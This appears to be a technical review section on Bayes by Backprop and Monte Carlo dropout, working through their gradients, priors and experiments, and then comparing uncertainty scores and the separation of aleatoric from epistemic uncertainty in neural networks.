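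$$\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The complexity cost of a weight is zero when the weight's distribution equals the prior. It grows as the mean moves away from zero and as the distribution narrows. A weight therefore gets a small standard deviation only if narrowing the distribution improves the fit to the data by more than it raises the complexity cost.

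Blundell and colleagues also interpret the complexity cost as a compression cost, following the description-length argument of Hinton and van Camp. Under a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a weight with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2 adds about 2.4 bits to the description length. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) uses the same interpretation to shrink networks, because a noisy weight takes far fewer bits to describe than an exact one. However, Blier and Ollivier (2018) found in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that variational methods compressed the training data surprisingly badly, even though they minimize the length of the compressed message. Simple incremental encodings did much better. Blier and Ollivier suggest that this poor compression may explain why variational methods have performed relatively poorly in deep learning.

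### Gradients through a random draw

Gradient descent uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The likelihood term of the loss is an average over random weights that has no formula in a deep network, so the algorithm has to estimate it from samples. But a sampled weight is just a number, such as 0.5, and has no derivative with respect to $\mu$ or $\sigma$.

The solution is to separate the randomness from the trainable numbers. One draws $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which involves no trainable numbers, and then computes the weight:

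$$w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

This gives $w$ the required distribution. It also makes $w$ an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once $\epsilon$ is known, with derivatives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial \mu} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial \sigma} = \epsilon$$

Raising $\mu$ raises the sampled weight by the same amount. Raising $\sigma$ moves the weight further from its mean, in the direction of the draw. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, already gives the derivative of the cost with respect to $w$, and the chain rule then gives the derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

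Blundell and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Researchers had already used the same technique for generative models with random hidden units, but those models had perhaps thousands of such units, and a network easily has a hundred times as many weights.

### The seven steps

Each training step of Bayes by Backprop proceeds as follows, with every operation applied to all weights at once:

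1. Draw $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ for every weight.
2. Compute the weights $w = \mu + \log(1+\exp(\rho))\,\epsilon$.
3. Let $\theta = (\mu,\rho)$.
4. Compute the sampled cost $f(w,\theta) = \log q(w\mid\theta) - \log p(w) - \log p(D\mid w)$.
5. Compute the gradient for the mean:
$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}$$
6. Compute the gradient for the parameter of the standard deviation:
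$$\Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+\exp(-\rho)} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$
7. Update both with a learning rate $\eta$: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\Delta_\mu$ and $\rho \leftarrow \rho - \eta\Delta_\rho$.

Each gradient has two terms because $\theta$ changes the sampled weight and also appears directly in $\log q(w\mid\theta)$. The factor $1/(1+\exp(-\rho))$ is the rate at which $\sigma$ changes with $\rho$. Both gradients use the same $\partial f/\partial w$, so one backpropagation pass is enough to update both the mean and the standard deviation. When training uses small batches, each batch should include only a share of the complexity cost.

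Step 4 also uses the sampled weights to estimate the complexity cost, even when a formula for it exists. Blundell and colleagues found this neither better nor worse than using the formula, but sampling lets the user choose any prior whose density is easy to compute.

The random draws also make random starting values unnecessary. A network normally needs them because identical hidden units would otherwise receive identical updates and stay identical. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) started every mean at zero and every standard deviation at the prior's, and relied on the draws to make the units differ.

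### One step on a single weight

A model with one weight is small enough to compare a training step with the exact answer. Suppose each observation equals $w$ plus normal noise with variance 1, the prior on $w$ is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and four observations average 2. (The second number in $\mathcal{N}$ is the variance.)

With normal distributions, the reciprocals of the variances add. The prior and the four observations each contribute 1, for a total of 5, so the posterior variance is 0.2. The posterior mean is the sum of the observations, 8, divided by 5. The exact posterior is therefore $\mathcal{N}(1.6,\,0.2)$, with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

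Apart from constants, the sampled cost is

$$f = -\log\sigma - \frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{w^2}{2} + 2(w-2)^2$$

The first two terms are $\log q$, the third comes from the prior and the last from the four observations. Start at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and suppose the random draw is $\epsilon=0.5$, which makes the weight 0.5. The derivative with respect to the weight is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = -\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2} + w + 4(w-2) = -0.5+0.5-6 = -6$$

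The two gradients follow, written for $\sigma$ instead of $\rho$ to keep the numbers simple:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_\mu &= -6 + \frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2} = -6+0.5 = -5.5\\
\Delta_\sigma &= -6\times 0.5 + \Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma}+\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3}\Big) = -3-0.75 = -3.75
\end{aligned}
$$

Gradient descent subtracts the gradients, so this step increases both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. That is the right direction for $\mu$, which has to rise from 0 to 1.6, but the wrong one for $\sigma$, which has to fall from 1 to 0.45. The gradient for $\rho$ is −3.75 times 0.632, or about −2.37. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean moves to 0.055 and the standard deviation to about 1.015.

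For this model, the gradients simplify to $5w-8$ for the mean and $(5w-8)\epsilon - 1/\sigma$ for the standard deviation. Averaging over $\epsilon$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\mu] = 5\mu-8, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_\sigma] = 5\sigma-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

At the starting point these are −8 and +4, so an average step does reduce $\sigma$. Both are zero only at $\mu=1.6$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{0.2}$, the mean and standard deviation of the exact posterior. Bayes by Backprop can find the exact posterior here because it is a normal distribution over a single weight and so belongs to the chosen family, which is almost never true of a real network's posterior.

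Different draws from the same starting point give very different gradients:

| Draw $\epsilon$ | Gradient for $\mu$ | Gradient for $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −13 | 12 |
| −0.5 | −10.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | −3.75 |
| 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Average over all draws | −8 | 4 |

The gradient for $\mu$ has the wrong sign in only about 5% of draws, compared with about half for $\sigma$. The gradient for $\sigma$ averages 4 with a standard deviation of 10.7, and averaging ten draws still leaves a standard deviation of 3.4. The standard deviation of a weight is therefore much harder to learn than its mean, at least from this starting point. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) attributes the slow convergence of Bayes by Backprop to such noise, since training often uses a single draw per step, and notes that users typically add a technique to reduce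 the noise.

The same example shows the advantage of Blundell and colleagues' method over that of Graves, whose gradient for the variance was biased. The correct gradient of the likelihood cost with respect to $\sigma^2$ is half the average second derivative of the loss, which is 2 here. Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Graves replaced them with squared first derivatives, summed over the training examples. At the starting point, this replacement averages at least 10, so it would shrink the variance much too fast. Graves expected the approximation to improve as the network fit the data better. It does so here, but until then more draws cannot remove the error.

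### The mixture prior

The freedom to choose a prior mattered in practice, because a plain normal prior worked badly. Blundell and colleagues replaced it with a mixture of two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

$$p(w) = \prod_j \Big[\pi\,\mathcal{N}\big(w_j;0,\sigma_1^2\big) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}\big(w_j;0,\sigma_2^2\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is larger than $\sigma_2$, and $\pi$ is the wide distribution's share of the mixture. The narrow distribution reflects an expectation that many weights are nearly zero, while the wide one allows some to be large.

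*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* uses a prior that mixes two zero-mean normal distributions, and its experiments tried standard deviations $\sigma_1$ from 0.14 to 1 and $\sigma_2$ from about 0.0003 to 0.0025. With equal proportions ($\pi=0.5$), $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=0.0025$, the negative logarithm of the prior density is about 6.1 higher at a weight of 0.5 than at zero, and about 6.5 higher at a weight of 1. The mixture thus penalises weights for moving away from zero, but the penalty grows slowly once they have left its neighbourhood. Under a single normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, the increases would be 12.5 and 50. A wider normal prior would tolerate large weights but would barely favour zero over small ones.

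#### Keeping the prior fixed during training

The user has to choose $\pi$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they fitted these by gradient descent along with the variational parameters. The prior has very few parameters, while the variational distribution has two per weight, so the prior can adapt much faster. Early in training it therefore adapts to the poor initial weights. The complexity cost then penalises moving away from those weights, which slows training or leaves it stuck in a bad solution.

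Some statisticians also object on principle to fitting a prior to the data. Hinton and van Camp, who fitted their prior this way, called it "a funny kind of prior".

Graves's speech experiments give mixed evidence on fitting the prior. When he trained a single value for each weight, fitting a normal prior raised the phoneme error rate from 27.4 to 35.1, apparently because the prior became far too narrow. But when he trained a mean and a variance for each weight, his best result came from a fitted prior. Blundell and colleagues' explanation for why fitting the prior fails may therefore depend on the starting weights and on how fast each set of parameters learns. They also used data to choose their own prior, selecting its settings by performance on held-out examples, but they kept it fixed during training.

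### The founding experiments

#### Handwritten digits

In their main test, Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units to classify MNIST digits. They trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and measured the error on 10,000 test images. They applied the same protocol to dropout and plain gradient descent.

| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units per layer | 1,200 units per layer |
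|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, plain Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With 1,200 units per layer, Bayes by Backprop with the mixture prior had an error of 1.32%, compared with 1.36% for dropout. The difference is four images out of 10,000, which could easily be due to chance. Blundell and colleagues describe the performance as comparable to dropout's, "perhaps slightly better".

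The choice of prior made a much larger difference. With a plain Gaussian prior, the largest network had an error of 2.04%. It made 72 more mistakes than with the mixture prior and also did worse than plain gradient descent. The error with the Gaussian prior also increased with network size. Learning a distribution for every weight therefore did not improve accuracy by itself.

Plain gradient descent reached a low test error fastest and then overfitted. Bayes by Backprop and dropout needed similar numbers of passes through the data, but each step of Bayes by Backprop took about twice as long. Bayes by Backprop's small advantage over dropout appeared only after 600 passes. Its sampled weights covered a wider range than the weights from dropout or plain gradient descent, as expected with a prior that tolerates large weights.

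These figures are all error rates. The experiment did not measure whether the network's predictions were less certain for the digits it misclassified, or for images that were not digits.

#### Removing weights

If a weight's standard deviation is large compared with its mean, the network has trained with many different values of that weight, often including values near zero, so setting it to zero should do little harm. Blundell and colleagues ranked all 2.4 million weights of a trained network by $|\mu|/\sigma$, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, and removed the weights with the lowest ratios.

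| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

The network kept nearly all of its accuracy after losing 95% of its weights. The ratios also fell into two groups, one on each side of the 75% cut-off, so the learned standard deviations seem to distinguish weights that matter from weights that do not. This is the best evidence in the paper that the standard deviations carry useful information, but it is indirect evidence for predictive uncertainty, because they could rank weights correctly by importance without being the right size.

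The full network's error of 1.24% differs from the 1.32% in the main comparison because Blundell and colleagues took this network from the end of training instead of choosing it by its validation cost. That difference is twice the gap between Bayes by Backprop and dropout, which is another reason to treat the two methods as tied.

Graves introduced this way of removing weights in 2011. Blundell and colleagues report that he removed at most 11% of the weights while keeping good performance, but he actually removed 78%, and phoneme error rose only from 23.8 to 24.0 before any retraining. The 11% may come from his table, where 11.5% is the share of weights remaining after a more severe cut. Blundell and colleagues extended his result to a network about seventeen times larger.

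#### A regression curve

To examine uncertainty directly, Blundell and colleagues generated noisy points from a wavy curve,

$$y = x + 0.3\sin\big(2\pi(x+\epsilon)\big) + 0.3\sin\big(4\pi(x+\epsilon)\big)+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ here is noise in the data. They then fitted an ordinary network and a Bayes by Backprop network to the points. Both plots extend beyond the training points and show the median prediction with an interquartile range, the band that contains the middle half of the predictions.

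Where there were no data, the band of the Bayes by Backprop network widened, because many curves fit the same points and the sampled networks extrapolated differently. The ordinary network followed one curve with almost no spread. Widening away from the data is what one wants from a Bayesian method, but the evidence for it here is a single figure for a problem with one input. Blundell and colleagues did not compare the band with an exact posterior, so the figure cannot establish that it widened by the right amount.

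#### Edible and poisonous mushrooms

The last experiment used the sampled weights to make decisions. An agent sees the features of a mushroom from a standard data set and either eats it or leaves it. Eating an edible mushroom earns a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one earns −35 half of the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of −15. Leaving a mushroom earns 0 and does not reveal whether it was edible.

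The agents' networks predicted the reward for each action. Three agents used the epsilon-greedy rule, choosing a random action 0%, 1% and 5% of the time respectively. The Bayes by Backprop agent used Thompson sampling, but averaged the predictions from two draws of the weights instead of using one, which makes its choices slightly less varied. The experiment measured regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that eats every edible mushroom and no others.

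The agent that never acted at random ate nothing for about 1,000 steps and then suddenly began to eat. The agent with 5% random actions kept losing reward to unnecessary exploration. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both actions from the beginning and soon made almost no mistakes. Variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, which could have made the agent stop exploring too early, but Blundell and colleagues did not observe this. The results are averages over five runs of one task.

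Later tests on other decision problems were less favourable. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many agents on the mushroom task and on other data sets turned into similar problems, with 50 runs each. The table gives each agent's regret as a percentage of the regret of an agent that acts at random, and its mean rank across the whole suite of problems. Lower is better for both.

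| Agent | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, default settings | 3.57 | 12.61 | 58.19 | 22.55 | 39.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop, tuned on Statlog | 4.08 | 1.86 | 38.50 | 13.76 | 34.4 |
| Dropout, default settings | 5.57 | 2.35 | 30.65 | 17.55 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary network, no exploration | 6.68 | 2.85 | 27.74 | 12.73 | 28.7 |
| Bayesian regression on the last layer | 2.22 | 0.91 | 29.91 | 11.44 | 22.0 |

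Bayes by Backprop beat both dropout and the ordinary network on the mushroom task, where it had also done well in the original experiment. On the other three data sets, its default version was worse than an ordinary network that did not explore. Tuning sometimes helped, but a version tuned on the mushroom task had a regret of 10.93 on that task, about three times that of the default settings.

Riquelme and colleagues attribute these failures to slow convergence. Bayes by Backprop learns what to predict and how uncertain to be at the same time, and an agent has to act before either has converged. Its poor choices then determine which data it collects next. The agent in the last row avoids the problem by training an ordinary network and calculating an exact posterior for a linear model on top of it. Slow convergence is a plausible explanation because the gradients for the standard deviations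 are noisy. It also means the table is not a fair measure of Bayes by Backprop on a fixed data set, where training can continue until it converges.

Lipton and colleagues had better results with a harder kind of decision, where the reward comes only after a series of actions. Their agent asked a simulated user questions to book cinema tickets, and chose each action with one draw of the weights. It completed 49–50% of the bookings, compared with 27% for an epsilon-greedy agent and 25% for one with an ensemble-like network. It also did significantly better with real users. But no agent succeeded without example dialogues from a simple hand-written program, which showed that a reward existed. Disagreement between the sampled networks helped the agent explore around known successes, but was not enough to find the first one. The main experiments used 100 example dialogues, although even one successful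 example could be enough to start the learning.

### Predictions and the difference from dropout noise

A trained Bayes by Backprop network makes predictions the way Monte Carlo dropout does, from the average and spread of $T$ random passes. Each pass draws a new $\epsilon$ for every weight and computes $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, instead of drawing a dropout mask. Using only the means $\mu$, as Graves did, gives a single fast prediction but no spread. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the method this way, and lists its main drawbacks as twice as many parameters and extra computation in both training and prediction.

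The two methods differ in what determines the size of the noise. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, make the comparison easy by studying Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit by normal noise instead of switching it on or off. In one version of their analysis, this is equivalent to giving each weight the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\theta,\ \alpha\theta^2\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

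where $\theta$ is now the trained value of one weight and $r$ is the dropout rate. The standard deviation is always the same fraction of the weight's size. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a weight of 2 has a standard deviation of 2, and a weight of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, however much or little the data reveal about either. Ranking weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ would be useless here, since every weight has the same ratio.

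Bayes by Backprop can give a large weight almost no noise and a small weight a lot of noise. In the one-weight example, the best standard deviation is 0.45 after four observations, and 400 observations with the same average would reduce it to 0.05. With a fixed dropout rate, the noise can't shrink like this unless the weight itself changes. Monte Carlo dropout also switches all the weights leading out of a unit on or off together, while Bayes by Backprop, with its mean-field Gaussian, draws each one separately.

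An intermediate option is to learn the dropout rate. Kingma and colleagues call this variational dropout. They treat $\alpha$ as another parameter of the variational distribution, so training can adjust it to the data.

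## Turning sampled predictions into uncertainty scores

Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop both produce $T$ predictions for each input. Most applications need a single number, for example to decide which X-rays a doctor should check first. In regression, that number is usually the variance of these predictions plus the variance of the label noise. In classification, each prediction is a list of class probabilities, and the common ways of condensing the $T$ lists into one number do not all measure the same thing.

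### Scores for a classifier

Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$, and $\bar p_c$ its average over the passes. The predictive variance adds up how much each class's probability varies between passes:

$$V = \sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c\big)^2$$

The variation ratio uses only votes. In one version, each of the $T$ passes votes for its most probable class, and the score is $1-f/T$, where $f$ is the number of votes for the winning class. In another, each pass votes for a class drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. If every pass gives class A probability 0.51 and class B 0.49, the first version gives 0 and the second about 0.49, so a published variation ratio is hard to interpret without the voting rule.

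The other scores use entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.693. The predictive entropy $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the separate passes. Their difference is the mutual information:

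$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

In the second form, which Mucsányi and colleagues derive, mutual information is the average KL divergence of the passes from their mean, so it is zero only if all passes agree. The usual interpretation is that expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, and predictive entropy is the total.

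Mutual information, a term from information theory, is the amount that learning the input's label is expected to reveal about the weights. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) give a more practical interpretation in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. If the passes came from the exact posterior, mutual information would equal the extra log loss expected from using the averaged prediction instead of predicting with the right weights.

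The table gives all five scores for a two-class problem.

| Passes | Predictive variance | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0 | tie | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.480 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Half 90/10, half 60/40 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| All 99/1 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

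When every pass predicts 50/50, the passes agree that the two classes are equally likely. Each pass is nearly certain when half predict 99/1 and half 1/99, but the passes disagree. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so the predictive entropy is the same, but mutual information distinguishes them. If the passes predict 90/10 and 60/40, the first class is the most likely in every pass, so the variation ratio is zero despite the disagreement.

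Predictive variance and mutual information both measure disagreement among the sampled predictions, but they can rank inputs differently. If the predictions differ only slightly, mutual information is roughly half the sum of each class's variance divided by its average probability. The same variance therefore adds more to mutual information when the class has a low average probability.

The choice of score can affect comparisons between methods. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, scores Monte Carlo dropout by mutual information over 20 passes, but scores a deep ensemble (several separately trained networks) by the sum of its per-class variances. A difference between the two could therefore come from the score as well as the method. Energy and other scores computed from the logits of one pass need no sampling.

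### Networks that output their own noise level

In Gal and Ghahramani's regression formula, the noise variance $1/\tau$ is the same for every input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, let it vary. Their network has two outputs for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution:

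$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)$$

The network can learn $\sigma^2$ without labels for the noise. A large variance shrinks the first term but raises the second, and for a given error the best variance is the squared error. The network therefore learns to output a large variance for the kinds of input where its errors stay large. This includes regions that the network fits badly, even when the labels there contain no noise.

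With dropout switched on, each pass gives its own $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$, and the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t-\bar\mu\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If the four passes in the earlier two-unit example also gave noise variances of 1, 3, 2 and 2, the aleatoric part would be their average, 2, and the epistemic part would still be 13. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses this method for pulse signals recorded with a light sensor, but warns that the two parts tend to rise and fall together.

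The version for classification adds the noise to the logits. As Mucsányi and colleagues describe it, the network outputs a variance for every logit, draws noisy logits, and averages their softmax probabilities. Prediction then needs two levels of sampling. For each of 30 dropout masks, they average over many noisy logits, so each mask's prediction includes the noise, and predictions disagree only because the masks differ. The inner draws take little computation because they repeat only the softmax.

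### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to the passes

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, and their sum $S$ determines how tightly it concentrates around its mean. *Evidential* networks output these parameters directly in a single pass and use $K/S$ as the uncertainty, where $K$ is the number of classes. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, calculate $S$ from dropout passes instead. They take the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the predicted class's probability and solve the Dirichlet variance formula for $S$:

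$$S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

If two passes predict 90/10 and 60/40, $m$ is 0.75 and $v$ is 0.0225, which gives $S=7.3$ and $u=0.27$. If they predict 99/1 and 1/99, $S$ falls to 0.04 and $u$ rises to about 49. If all passes agree, $v$ and $u$ are both zero, even at 50/50, because the score measures only disagreement between passes.

Hoblos and colleagues argue that a standard deviation does not convey the full character of a distribution, but their own score depends only on the mean and variance of one class. Except at extreme splits, where $S$ can turn negative and they take its absolute value, the score ranks inputs exactly as $v/(m(1-m))$ would, so the Dirichlet distribution changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

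On MNIST, the uncertainty was 0.33 for test digits, 0.53 for very noisy digits and 19.19 for pictures of clothing. On a table of *Titanic* passengers, noise reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 62.9%, but the median uncertainty rose only from 0.026 to 0.028. Hoblos and colleagues compared their score with two evidential networks, but not with the entropy or mutual information of the same dropout passes, so their experiments can't show whether the Dirichlet step improves on these simpler scores.

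### How many passes are needed

Papers use from 10 to 1,000 passes. The sampling error of an average over $T$ passes falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many passes.

The spread of the predictions is often harder to estimate than their mean. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the variance estimated from $T$ passes has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 47% for 10 passes, 14% for 100 and 4.5% for 1,000. Ten passes may be enough to separate inputs whose variances differ tenfold, but not to rank inputs with similar variances.

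The estimate of mutual information is also too low on average when $T$ is small, because a few passes may happen to agree. In the 99/1 and 1/99 example, the true value is 0.637, but the estimate averages 0.32 with two passes, 0.59 with ten and 0.63 with 100. A threshold chosen with 100 passes will therefore flag too few inputs if the deployed system uses ten.

Running more forward passes brings a score closer to its value under the variational distribution, but does not correct any mismatch between that distribution and the posterior.

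#### Computation and delay

Running the passes in parallel, as Gal and Ghahramani suggest, reduces the delay but not the total computation. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds and the hardware can run 25 at once without slowing down, a hundred passes take four rounds, or 40 milliseconds. The delay may matter most for a car that must react quickly, but a service that processes millions of images still has to pay for the computation in every pass.

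The position of the dropout layers can affect the amount of computation more than $T$ does. Ray applies dropout only before the last layer, so the output of the earlier layers is the same in every pass and needs computing only once. The last layer turns 512 numbers into 10 logits, and repeating it 20 times takes about 100,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to the rest of the network. This shortcut is unavailable when dropout comes before every layer, or when Bayes by Backprop gives every weight a distribution. Bayes by Backprop is also harder to run in parallel, because each pass in the basic algorithm needs newly drawn weights, while dropout passes can share one set of stored weights and differ only in their masks.

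### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate

If the split works, some inputs should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and others the reverse. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between expected entropy and mutual information ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across twelve methods on ImageNet, including Monte Carlo dropout and Kendall and Gal's classifier. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

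Bayes by Backprop was not among the twelve methods, but *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two scores for a model it labels BBB, the usual abbreviation for Bayes by Backprop. The correlation fell when the samples with the highest total uncertainty were removed, and the paper concludes that the models had learned to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. This is weak evidence, because the total is the sum of the two scores, and removing the samples with the highest totals tends to lower the correlation anyway.

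The two scores overlap partly because they are calculated from the same class probabilities. If every pass gives the same class a probability of 99%, both scores must be small, so a data set full of easy images will produce a high correlation. Ambiguous inputs may also be rare in the training data, which would make them uncertain in both senses.

#### How much correlation is unavoidable

Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part using images labeled by several people. The correlation between the entropy of the human labels and the disagreement among each model's predictions was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas.

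Paplhám and colleagues dispute this interpretation. They took the distribution of about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image as the true one, and measured epistemic uncertainty as regret, the amount by which the network's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. The correlation between ambiguity and regret was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.62 on eight other image collections. A high correlation between the estimates may therefore reflect a real correlation between ambiguity and regret, for example if a network errs mostly on ambiguous images.

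The figures of 0.39 and 0.87 differ largely because regret includes mistakes that all passes share, while disagreement does not. Mucsányi and colleagues treat these shared mistakes as a separate quantity, bias. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between bias and label ambiguity was above 0.59 for every method. How much correlation is unavoidable therefore depends on whether a confident, unanimous mistake counts as epistemic uncertainty.

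#### A test with known answers

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real regression data sets but, instead of using human labels, generated labels from known distributions over functions, with known noise. This let them calculate the correct uncertainty for every input.

The true posterior variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was slightly higher for Monte Carlo dropout, at 0.50, and lower for a deep ensemble, at 0.36. By this measure, the overlap is much less serious than the ImageNet figures suggest. However, regression is an easier case because the noise estimate has its own output instead of sharing the class probabilities.

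The estimates are worse if epistemic uncertainty includes the error of the prediction itself. Wizgall and colleagues define this broader quantity as the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the network's prediction and the correct posterior mean. Under this definition, the correlation between dropout's two estimates was 0.24 higher than the correlation between the true quantities. All 17 methods tracked the posterior variance better than the broader quantity. This can happen because an underfitted network's passes can agree closely on a wrong answer.

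#### Whether separate scores help

Some methods make the scores less alike. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the entropy of an ordinary softmax output with the Mahalanobis detector's distance from the training features, and the correlation fell to 0.15. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate sets of parameters for the two kinds of uncertainty, one to predict reducible error and the other persistent label ambiguity, and reports much lower correlations on five benchmarks. But a low correlation does not show that the estimates are accurate, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the noise. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates.

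A more useful test is whether two scores lead to better decisions than one. Paplhám and colleagues used fourteen methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, to reject uncertain inputs and so limit both total loss and regret. On most of their data sets, loss and regret ranked the inputs so similarly that one perfect score would have been almost enough to limit both. On the two data sets where the rankings clearly differed, using the best weighted sum of a method's two scores instead of its best single score brought the results only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum (median over methods).

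## What the two methods require of training

Monte Carlo dropout works with ordinary training if the network has dropout layers, but the user's training settings determine how much its predictions vary between forward passes. Bayes by Backprop learns the amount of noise in the weights from the data, but it needs more parameters and its gradients are noisy. Users also often have to adjust its KL term by hand before the network trains well.

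### What determines the size of dropout uncertainty

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, study a network simple enough to solve exactly. It adds up $K$ units, each of which contributes the same weight $w$ when it is on, and it has to predict a single number from labels with average $\bar y$. If the dropout rate is $r$ and nothing rescales the kept units, minimising the squared error gives

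$$w = \frac{\bar y}{K(1-r)+r}, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2} \approx \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\bar y^2}{K}$$

With 500 units and an average label of 10, the variance is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. The formula includes neither the number of labels nor their spread, so the variance is the same after ten million labels as after ten. The exact posterior variance of an average, by contrast, shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

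To check the formula, Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 labels with a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2 the measured variances were 0.058 and 0.076, and at 0.5 they were 0.214 and 0.249. They attributed the excess over the formula to sampling noise, but they drew a million outputs, so the sampling error should be far below one per cent. A more likely cause is that the weights did not all converge to the same value, since unequal weights with the same sum give a larger variance. The dropout rate affected the variance much more than the noise in the labels did.

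Because of the factor $\bar y^2$, the uncertainty depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. In the 500-unit network with a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 2.2% of the average label, which is 0.4 degrees for an average of 20 °C but 6.6 degrees for the same temperatures in kelvin. Subtracting the average from the labels before training avoids most of this effect.

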